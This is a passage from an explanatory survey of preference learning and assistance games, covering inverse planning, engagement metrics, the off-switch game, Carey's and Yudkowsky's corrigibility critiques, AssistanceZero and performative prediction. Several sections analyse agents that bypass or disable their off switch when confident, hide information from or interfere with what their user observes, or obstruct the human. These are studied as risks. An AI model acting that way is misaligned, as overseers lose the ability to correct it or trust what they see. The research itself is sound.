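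They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so a reasonable pair seems to contain choices that the behaviour does not determine.

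This part of the argument is weaker. Human behaviour is complicated too, so even the shortest program that reproduces it may be long, and that program might well contain something like real wants and real biases. If people do work roughly that way, Occam's razor might favour the reasonable pair over the degenerate ones, if only slightly.

The sign-flipping problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes a couple of minus signs, and whether the program becomes slightly longer or shorter depends on the programming language. Such a difference in length would be an odd basis for deciding whether a reader loves news or hates it.

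### Adding assumptions

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

In one of their examples, a poker player named Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call is consistent with both explanations. Knowing how she reasoned would show which is right, since she would work out the odds from the cards if she wanted the money, but read Bob's manner if she wanted to flatter him. Somebody would still have to determine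 which process in her brain represents "chance of winning". Her friends would more likely watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, and interpret that using their existing assumptions about people.

Asking the user directly does not solve the problem either. What a reader says is also behaviour, and a reader who always picked the worst option would describe her tastes wrongly. Combining different kinds of evidence helps once the designer assumes how each kind relates to what the reader wants. Suppose she clicks on news but says she prefers essays. If β is 0.5 for clicks and 2 for statements, the odds are about 4.5 to 1 that she prefers essays. Swapping the two values gives the same odds in favour of news.

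### Learning the user's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn the planner instead of having a designer specify it. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys late nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

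The method relied on the extra assumption that the demonstrator planned in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumed either that the program knew the true rewards for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator was close to rational. The demonstrators were simulated walkers in small grid mazes with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One walker was perfectly rational, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and noisy versions of these six brought the total to twelve. A neural network learned to imitate the planning, and the program then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner collects when it pursues the inferred rewards.

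| Method | Average over all twelve | Walker with noise but no other bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to assume a perfectly rational walker | 67% | 9% |
| Network trained to assume a Boltzmann-rational walker | 80% | 91% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% | 91% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86% | 91% |
| Learn both together with no such starting point | 3% | 3% |

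The last row roughly matches what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The inferred rewards were almost worthless when nothing favoured sensible planners over perverse ones, but a modest assumption of near-rationality raised the score from 3% to 86%.

Shah and colleagues reached a mixed conclusion, because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact planning algorithm. For the perfectly rational walker, the exact algorithm scored 98%, against 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. They judged that this loss outweighed the gain from learning biases. That holds for the walkers without noise, but the exact algorithm, which assumed rationality, scored only 9% on the noisy walker with no other bias and 72% on average. Learning the planner was therefore worthwhile when the assumption of rationality was badly wrong. It is unclear whether this would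 work for people, because they may have different biases in different tasks and nobody can give the program 7,000 cases in which their true rewards are known.

A user's biases can sometimes help an agent infer their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes an example with a hole between a walker and two rewards. A rational walker stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one that is. An over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an agent that knows about the optimism can learn more from this walker's behaviour.

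### How small errors in the user model become large ones

Every practical user model is somewhat wrong, so a designer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper gives an exact condition for models that would recover an adequate reward function if they were correct. An error in such a model is harmless only if the real user behaves just as the modelled user would with a reward function equivalent to the real user's.

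A wrong β can meet this condition. A reader with β = 0.5 who values news 1 unit more than essays clicks exactly like a reader with β = 2 who values it 0.25 units more. A recommender that wrongly assumes β = 2 for the first reader will underestimate how strongly she prefers news, but with enough clicks it will still rank the articles correctly. Most human biases do not simply rescale preferences in this way.

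The 2022 analysis classified inferred reward functions only as equivalent or not equivalent to the true one, so it could not distinguish a small error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the error with a distance between reward functions that Skalse and other co-authors introduced in 2023. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike. Skalse and Abate call a user model ε-robust to a given mistake if the inferred reward function is guaranteed to lie within ε of the true one. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the user model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

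A small change in behaviour can reverse the preference a recommender infers. For example, a reader slightly prefers essays and would click on news 49% of the time, but the news sits at the top of the page and a few stray clicks raise the figure to 51%. With β = 2, the recommender infers that news is worth 0.02 more to her than essays, when it is worth 0.02 less. The inferred and true reward functions rank everything in opposite orders, so their distance is 1, the maximum. This hardly matters if she is nearly indifferent, but if she cares a great deal and clicks carelessly, the same error could lead the recommender to show her the wrong articles for a year.

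A recommender that assumes the wrong discount rate can misjudge even the reader's strong preferences. Suppose a light article is worth 3 to her today, and a language lesson is worth 10 but pays off only after thirty days. If she discounts the future by 5% a day, the lesson is worth about 2.1 to her now, so she usually picks the article. A recommender that knows the article's value but assumes a discount of 1% a day will infer from her choices that the lesson's payoff is worth about 2.9. It will conclude that she would prefer the article even if the lesson paid off at once, though she would in fact value the lesson more than three times as highly.

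Mistakes about what else the user could have done can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) as showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

These theorems show how bad the error can be, not how bad it usually is. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, a wrong assumption sometimes barely reduced the reward and sometimes reduced it by over nine-tenths. Prior knowledge about what people plausibly want would narrow the range, but that is another assumption the behaviour does not provide.

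### When more engagement means less welfare

Online platforms commonly assume that people spend longer on what they like more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyse one way this assumption fails. They compare the user to a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest would rather the host took it away. They assume that the platform, like the host, aims only to please its users, so the harm comes from its user model and not from advertising.

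Each user in their model has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the impulsive side carries on to the next with probability p, whatever the considered side prefers. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the impulse doesn't strike, the considered side decides whether to stay. Its interest lasts beyond each item with probability q. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The expected welfare and length of a visit are then

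welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants. The second covers the items that follow because the user cannot stop. If welfare would be negative, the considered side foresees this and the user stays away altogether. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Lasting interest q | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
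| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

Two of these rows have visits of five items, but one user gets ten times as much value from them as the other. A platform that sees only visit length can't tell the two users apart. If it makes its content steadily more moreish, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. A designer who had taken the long visits as a sign of happiness would be baffled.

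Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v = 3 + p and q stays at 0.5, welfare rises until p is about 0.29, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.85, while engagement rises throughout.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds the user's interest for longer but is worth less per item, or both. A drawn-out series of instructional videos where one short video would do is an example of the second case. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives the user nearly the best result available.

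A platform can look for the difference outside the visits. The content is probably moreish if visits get longer while fewer people come, or if many users leave as soon as a suggested break interrupts them. The platform can also survey people after each visit. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with the length of the visit if q is greater than p, and eventually falls if q is less than p.

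All of these tests need an assumption about whose judgement counts. Kleinberg and colleagues take the considered side's preferences as the user's actual ones and treat the impulses as an obstacle. Many people would agree, but this is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A designer who took the impulses as the user's actual preferences could accept every number in the table and still prefer the visit with five items and a welfare of 1 to the one with two items and a welfare of 4.

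## How should an agent act while it is unsure what its user wants?

However carefully an agent watches its user, it will usually end up with a belief spread over several reward functions, and it has to act on that belief. The simplest rule is to choose the action that is best on average. Daniel Dewey proposed a version of this rule in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He was worried about agents such as AIXI, which maximise the reward they receive and so have a reason to seize control of whatever produces it. Dewey's agent instead keeps a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores complete histories. After history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

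Σ P(h′ | h, a) · Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′)

The outer sum runs over the complete histories h′ that might follow, and the inner sum runs over the utility functions U in the pool. Dewey left the designer to specify P(U | h′), the rule that turns experience into beliefs about utility, so the designer still faces the problem of unidentifiable preferences when choosing that rule.

Suppose the article recommender can also delete old articles from the reader's saved archive. Deleting them is worth +5 to her if she considers them clutter and −5 if she still means to read them. The recommender gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so deletion is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average. Leaving the archive alone is worth 0. If those are the only options, the recommender deletes the articles, just as it would if it were certain that deletion was worth 1.

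Uncertainty about the reward changes what an agent should do only when the agent can learn more about the reward before it commits itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent in an MDP with no way to learn more can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average. The obvious source of further information is the user.

### The assistance game

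Alan Fern and colleagues developed an early model of this situation, the hidden-goal MDP, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalised it into the assistance game, in which a human H and a robot R act in the same world. The game consists of

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
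- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depend on both players' actions;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ stands for whatever the human wants;
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ) and a discount factor γ.

The human knows the reward parameter θ and the robot doesn't, but both receive the same reward, so the robot's objective never changes. A robot that watches its user in the morning may learn that she wants coffee. This should make it better at getting her coffee, but should not make it want coffee itself.

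If the human's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) is fixed, the game becomes a POMDP with the robot as the only decision-maker. The state is the pair (s, θ), of which the robot observes only s. Because the probability of the human's action depends on θ, the robot can update its belief about θ as in inverse planning, with the human's policy as the user model. In the POMDP, unlike in inverse planning alone, the robot also takes future belief updates into account when it chooses its actions.

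Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the human's choices too, because a person who knows that a robot is learning from her may behave differently. In their example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

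Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to work as if alone would infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, use the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

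Users have a reason to teach a robot that learns what they want from their behaviour, and the robot will misread them if it takes their lessons for ordinary behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learned rewards from a demonstrated path across a grid. Over 500 random reward functions, it did better with demonstrations designed to teach than with demonstrations that collected the most reward.

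They proved that finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. This is much easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but it is still hard because the coordinator doesn't know θ and must tell the human what to do for every possible θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of joint instructions as |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|. With three actions each and ten possible values of θ, that is 177,147 at every step. The reduction assumes that both players can agree on a plan beforehand, which real users and robots can't do. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, drop that assumption and prove regret bounds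 for players who learn to coordinate over many rounds.

### Questions, waiting and open options

The main alternative to an assistance game is to learn a reward function first and optimise it afterwards. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before the robot does anything else. The robot can learn nothing more after the communication ends, so it acts on its average reward function, like the recommender that deletes the archive.

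Their example is a robot that has to bake a pie for someone without knowing which filling she wants, while she is at work and can't answer questions. A robot that plans to learn more later can make the crust, which any pie needs, and wait to choose the filling until she comes home. A robot that had to settle on a reward function first would either guess the filling or put off the crust until it knew which one she wanted.

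The assistant can also avoid asking some questions altogether. How the user wants spoiled food thrown away matters only if the ingredients have gone off, so the assistant can wait to see if they have. If she is going to help with the baking, it may not need to ask about the filling, because it can watch which fruit she picks up.

An agent following the best policy for the POMDP asks a question when the expected improvement in its later actions outweighs the drawbacks of asking, such as irritating the user with an interruption. The same calculation determines when it waits and when it prefers an action it can undo, so the designer doesn't have to program these behaviours as separate rules.

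It assumes that the user already knows what she wants and that her preferences don't change. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the first assumption and studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out which options she likes. Her early choices are partly experiments, so a robot that takes them as settled preferences will misread them.

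### Why an uncertain agent may accept an off switch

Letting a human switch the agent off is a special case of asking. An agent that pursues a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards. In the off-switch game, the robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

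In the archive example, acting at once has an expected reward of 1 and switching off has a reward of 0. Suppose the recommender instead announces the deletion and waits, and the reader never makes a mistake. With probability 0.6 the articles are clutter and she allows the deletion, which gives a reward of 5. With probability 0.4 she wants the articles and stops the deletion, which gives 0. The expected reward of waiting is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the recommender gains 2 over acting at once if it waits and leaves the switch alone. It does this because it shares her reward, and it needs no separate rule about obedience.

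Real readers press the wrong button sometimes. If she errs with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 5 − 0.4 × e × 5 = 3 − 5e

Deferring to the human is better than acting at once only if e, the probability that the human is wrong, is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the recommender's best guess, "delete", is wrong. More generally, if a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the agent should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the agent's own best guess, whatever the probability p that the action is good.

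| Probability that deletion is worth +5 | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking a faultless reader | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational human before acting is never worse for an agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that an agent certain of the human's preferences gains nothing by asking, even if the human is perfectly rational, and does worse by asking if the human ever errs.

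The agent has a reason to wait for the human's decision only because that decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which is never more than the better of the two.

For a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, there is a more general formula. Let the agent's belief about the action's value U be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

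Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, so the first term is large when the agent is very uncertain and the human responds strongly to what is at stake. C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess, and the second term is the loss such interventions would cause if they were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the second term is larger: a driverless car is taking a toddler to nursery school. The car shouldn't offer her an off switch, because it knows what it should do and she doesn't.

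Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that this analysis rests on unrealistic assumptions about normal distributions and the form of the human's errors. But the role of uncertainty doesn't seem to depend on those details. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version in which the robot first estimates the human's utilities from a signal she sends. It also concludes that, when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't enough on its own, since the table shows that an agent with p = 0.6 would still bypass a reader who errs half the time.

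### An agent that is unsure about the wrong things

Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the off-switch result depends on the designer getting too much right. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game. The agent has a reason to obey an order to stop only if the order carries information about the reward as the agent represents it. A programmer's mistake in the prior or reward function may remove that reason.

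In the archive example, suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that the articles are clutter, but a mistake in the prior makes the recommender 95% sure. The reader errs 10% of the time. The recommender calculates that asking is worth 5 × (0.95 − 0.1) = 4.25 and that deleting at once is worth 4.5, so it deletes. At a probability of 0.6, deleting is worth only 1 and asking is worth 2.5. Even if the reader had the chance to say "stop", the recommender would calculate a 68% chance that she had said it by mistake.

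A mistake in the reward function can be harder to repair. Suppose the designer assumed that a reader keeps an article only because she might finish it or need to look something up, but this reader keeps hers because her father sent them. No value of θ represents that reason, so however often she objects, the recommender can only adjust its estimates for the other two or treat her objections as errors.

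The natural response, making the agent less sure of itself, can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that serves customers with varying tastes and receives a noisy signal from each. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Extra uncertainty also wouldn't help the reader whose father sent the articles unless some of it covered reasons the designer hadn't thought of.

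Carey suggested that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, rather than the correctness of the whole prior and reward function. He also described difficulties with simple ways of building this into a value learner. The module would have to override the agent's calculations exactly when the agent calculates that the human is wrong, and the off-switch game gives the agent no reason to accept this.

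### An agent that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different worry, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. In the table, the tolerable error rate falls from 40% to 5% as the agent's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.95. If the agent learns values in a flawed way, it may become confident in the wrong ones, and by then it no longer treats the user's objections as useful evidence.

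An agent that can learn from something other than the user's decision may disable the switch, study the evidence and decide for itself. With a reader who errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 2.5. If the recommender could go through her old messages and then be wrong only 4% of the time, deciding for itself would be worth 3 − 5 × 0.04 = 2.8. The human's decision is the only source of information in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, and they note that other sources might give the robot a reason to disable its switch first.

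A defender can reasonably answer that such an agent is right to stop deferring if its verdicts really are wrong less often than the reader's, because she then gets more of what she wants by leaving the decision to it. But the recommender calculated its 4% from its own prior and user model, and if either is wrong in the way that Carey describes, the true figure could be 40%. A person who wants to be able to switch the agent off is mostly worried about that case. The off-switch game doesn't cover it, because the game shows that a well-designed agent will accept correction, and badly designed agents need correction more.

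Yudkowsky's argument has less force where the agent can't learn that much. The user's wants may be so complicated that the agent always remains somewhat uncertain about them, and if new situations keep raising new questions, she may remain the best source of answers for a long time. How long depends on how quickly the agent's other evidence improves, which the off-switch game can't model because it lasts only one round.

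### An agent that knows more than its user

In the original off-switch game, the reader knows exactly what the deletion is worth to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber and colleagues let each player have private information. They found that in the best joint strategy, the agent sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human it assists is perfectly rational.

A small example shows how this can happen. An assistant is about to buy its user a train ticket for a meeting. It can see whether the ticket is exchangeable, and she can't. She knows whether the meeting has been confirmed, and the assistant doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and they are worth the following to her:

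| | Meeting confirmed | Meeting not confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchangeable ticket | +5 | +1 |
| Fixed ticket | +2 | −5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user says yes when the meeting is confirmed. When it isn't, she expects the ticket to be worth −2 on average, so she says no. This policy is worth 1.75. If the assistant instead buys exchangeable tickets without asking and asks only about fixed ones, exchangeable tickets are worth 3 on average and fixed ones 1, so this policy is worth 2. The best policy therefore doesn't ask her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and they both want the same thing.

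Here the assistant could easily fix the problem by telling her what kind of ticket it is. It could then ask every time and still achieve 2. Garber and colleagues confirm that more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but they also find that when the players can exchange only a limited amount of information, letting them exchange more can make the agent defer less. An agent that knows far more than its user also could not tell her everything it knows in a form she could use.

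Private information can also give the agent a reason to control what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant can have an incentive to interfere with the human's observations when the human chooses according to the Boltzmann model. So an assistant that shares its user's reward function may still gain by hiding information from her, if it expects her to choose better without it.

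### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in small grid worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is set in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where a human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten kinds of block, counting air. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

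Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated human whose policy was fixed. The resulting assistant was no help. It learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the blueprint usually places the wrong block at first. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, and making other adjustments, raised its share of the house to 7%. They warn that this reward is no longer that of an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

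AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. One neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, proposes moves, and estimates how well the task is going. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program with superhuman strength at chess and Go, uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant makes one. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the human's placements and removals fell from 200 to 158.

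The choice of simulated human mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, 18 sessions in all, and compared eight user models with them. These are four of the eight:

| User model | Error in predicting people's actions (cross-entropy) | Share of the house built alone in 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained by PPO to maximise reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 96% |
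| Trained by AlphaZero to maximise reward | 6.85 | 97% |
| Trained to imitate the recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| People | | 42% |

The model in the first row, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational user, predicted people's actions worst and built much faster than people did. Assistants trained with either of the reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with the other simulated humans. The model that combined imitation with planning matched people's pace and produced the best assistants, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it for the rest of their experiments.

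Sixteen people then tested the result. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an assistant trained only to imitate a human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the expert's at 4.0 and the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to corrections impressed several of them. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

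The theory predicts that behaviour, since the assistant treats a broken block as evidence about the whole blueprint. The test was also easy in some respects, because the experimenters chose the house, the player could see it throughout, and nothing the assistant did could change what counted as finished. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings. That method is hard to apply to a game where most of the assistant's actions are steps in some direction.

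### Correcting a robot with one move

Learning from corrections can still fail if the robot's prior is strong enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Only the human knows which shape she wants.

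Suppose she wants A, and the robot gives A a probability of 0.2. She places her block at the side. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Someone who wanted A would always place the block at the side, and someone who wanted B would do so half the time. The robot's new belief in A is therefore

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓

so it still expects B and places its block on top. If she had started with the top instead, it would have been certain that she wanted B. Nothing she can do will get her shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this happens whenever the robot's prior for A is below one third, and that assuming a more rational human doesn't help. They call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

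Their remedy is a robot that expects the human to choose her move with its response in mind. It imagines her facing the simpler robot, which it assumes to be slightly random:

1. If she wants A, a block at the side is worth 0.68 points on average and a block on top −0.24.
2. If she wants B, a block at the side is worth 1.32 and a block on top 1.76, because the simpler robot responds more reliably to a block on top.
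3. A fully rational human would therefore place her block at the side only if she wants A, and on top only if she wants B.

(The numbers assume a prior of 0.2 and a rationality parameter of 1 for the simpler robot.) A robot that reasons this way becomes certain of A as soon as she places her block at the side, whatever its prior was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal joint strategy whenever each goal has its own signals and the human loses nothing by signalling. The robot can compute this strategy about as fast as it could plan if it already knew her goal.

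"Corrigible" has a narrower meaning here than in the off-switch debate. The human can steer the robot to any goal on its list, but the robot cannot recognise a goal that isn't on the list, and the game has no off switch. The proof holds only in the limit of a fully rational human, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test the method with people.

If users don't reason as the robot expects, the new robot can do worse than the old one. Suppose one user in five wants A, which matches the prior, and all users build as if they were alone. The old robot then fails the 20% of users who want A. The new robot serves all of them, but it builds A for the half of those wanting B who place their block at the side, so it fails 40% of users. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot still gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate, because it responds more strongly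 to what they do. A user who got the wrong shape could start with the top next time, but she would have to work that out herself, and a robot that kept learning from her would be changing its responses in the meantime.

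## What can an agent learn when its user adapts to it?

A reader who finds that one click on a murder story fills her page with murder stories for a week will soon stop clicking on them, even if she enjoys them. Her clicks then reflect both her tastes and how the recommender responded to her earlier clicks. The recommender is therefore learning about someone whose behaviour changes each time it applies what it has learned.

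### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a simple model of this feedback in 2020. They called it performative prediction, after the philosophers' term for utterances such as "I promise" that perform an act instead of describing something. A designer trains a model with parameters θ, and once the model is in use, new data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ. This can happen even if nobody is gaming the model. If a navigation program tells everyone leaving a concert that a country lane is the fastest way home, the lane fills up and the forecast is wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed the 2020 paper.

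Designers usually deal with bad forecasts by retraining on recent data, but the retrained model changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that the other model produced. In symbols,

θ_stable minimises Error(θ, D(θ_stable))

θ_optimal minimises Error(θ, D(θ))

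In the first line the data stay fixed while θ varies, and in the second they move with it.

Perdomo and colleagues' example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin can stand for a reader who sees, above each headline, the program's forecast of how likely she is to finish the article. Let x be +1 for news and −1 for essays. The program forecasts ½ + θx, and the true probability is

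½ + 0.1x + 0.25θx

The base effect, 0.1, is her own leaning towards news. The feedback strength, 0.25, is how far she follows the forecast. If the program starts with θ = 0, it forecasts 50% for everything, and retraining on the resulting data gives θ = 0.1. The next round gives 0.125, the one after gives 0.131, and retraining settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.133. But the program's average squared error is ¼ − 0.2θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.2.

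| θ | Forecast for news | True probability | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (first retraining) | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal forecast is off by five percentage points but still has the lowest error, because it makes the reader more predictable. Someone who finishes 65% of the news and 35% of the essays is easier to forecast than someone who finishes 63.3% and 36.7%. A designer who retrained the program to close the five-point gap would increase its error.

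Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably smooth and convex losses, retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε, the sensitivity, is the most the data distribution can move when θ changes by one unit. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as θ varies, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data change. For the coin, ε is 0.25 and γ/β is 1, so each retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable point.

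Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Suppose the loss is ½θ² − θz and deploying the model θ produces data z = 0.75θ. Each retraining sets θ equal to the latest z, so θ shrinks by a quarter every time and approaches 0. The loss of a model on its own data is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

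A designer can test whether a model is stable by retraining it once and checking whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that testing whether it is optimal is much harder, because the designer has to know what data every other model would have produced. For a recommender, that could mean trying many other policies on real readers.

The basic theory also assumes that D(θ) doesn't depend on what the program did before. It therefore can't describe the reader whose rating for politics rises with each politics article she receives, because the same policy gets different ratings after a hundred days than after one. Later versions add a state that carries over from one deployment to the next, which brings them closer to an ordinary MDP.

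### Users who have a model of the agent

D(θ) describes how a user responds to a policy but not why, so it is little help in predicting her response to a policy that nobody has tried. An agent could instead predict her response from what she believes and wants, including what she believes about the agent.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the POMDP for this purpose. In their interactive POMDP, the hidden state is a pair consisting of a state of the physical world and a model of the other agent. Some of these models are simple rules, such as "takes each action with a fixed but unknown probability". Others, which they call intentional, give the other agent beliefs, preferences and rational choice. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, so they can nest:

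- a level-0 reader has beliefs about the articles;
- a level-1 program has beliefs about the articles and about a level-0 reader;
- a level-2 reader has beliefs about the articles and about a program that is modelling her.

Beliefs can be nested through infinitely many levels, but in general a computer can then only approximate the optimal plan. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) therefore uses interactive POMDPs that stop at a fixed level.

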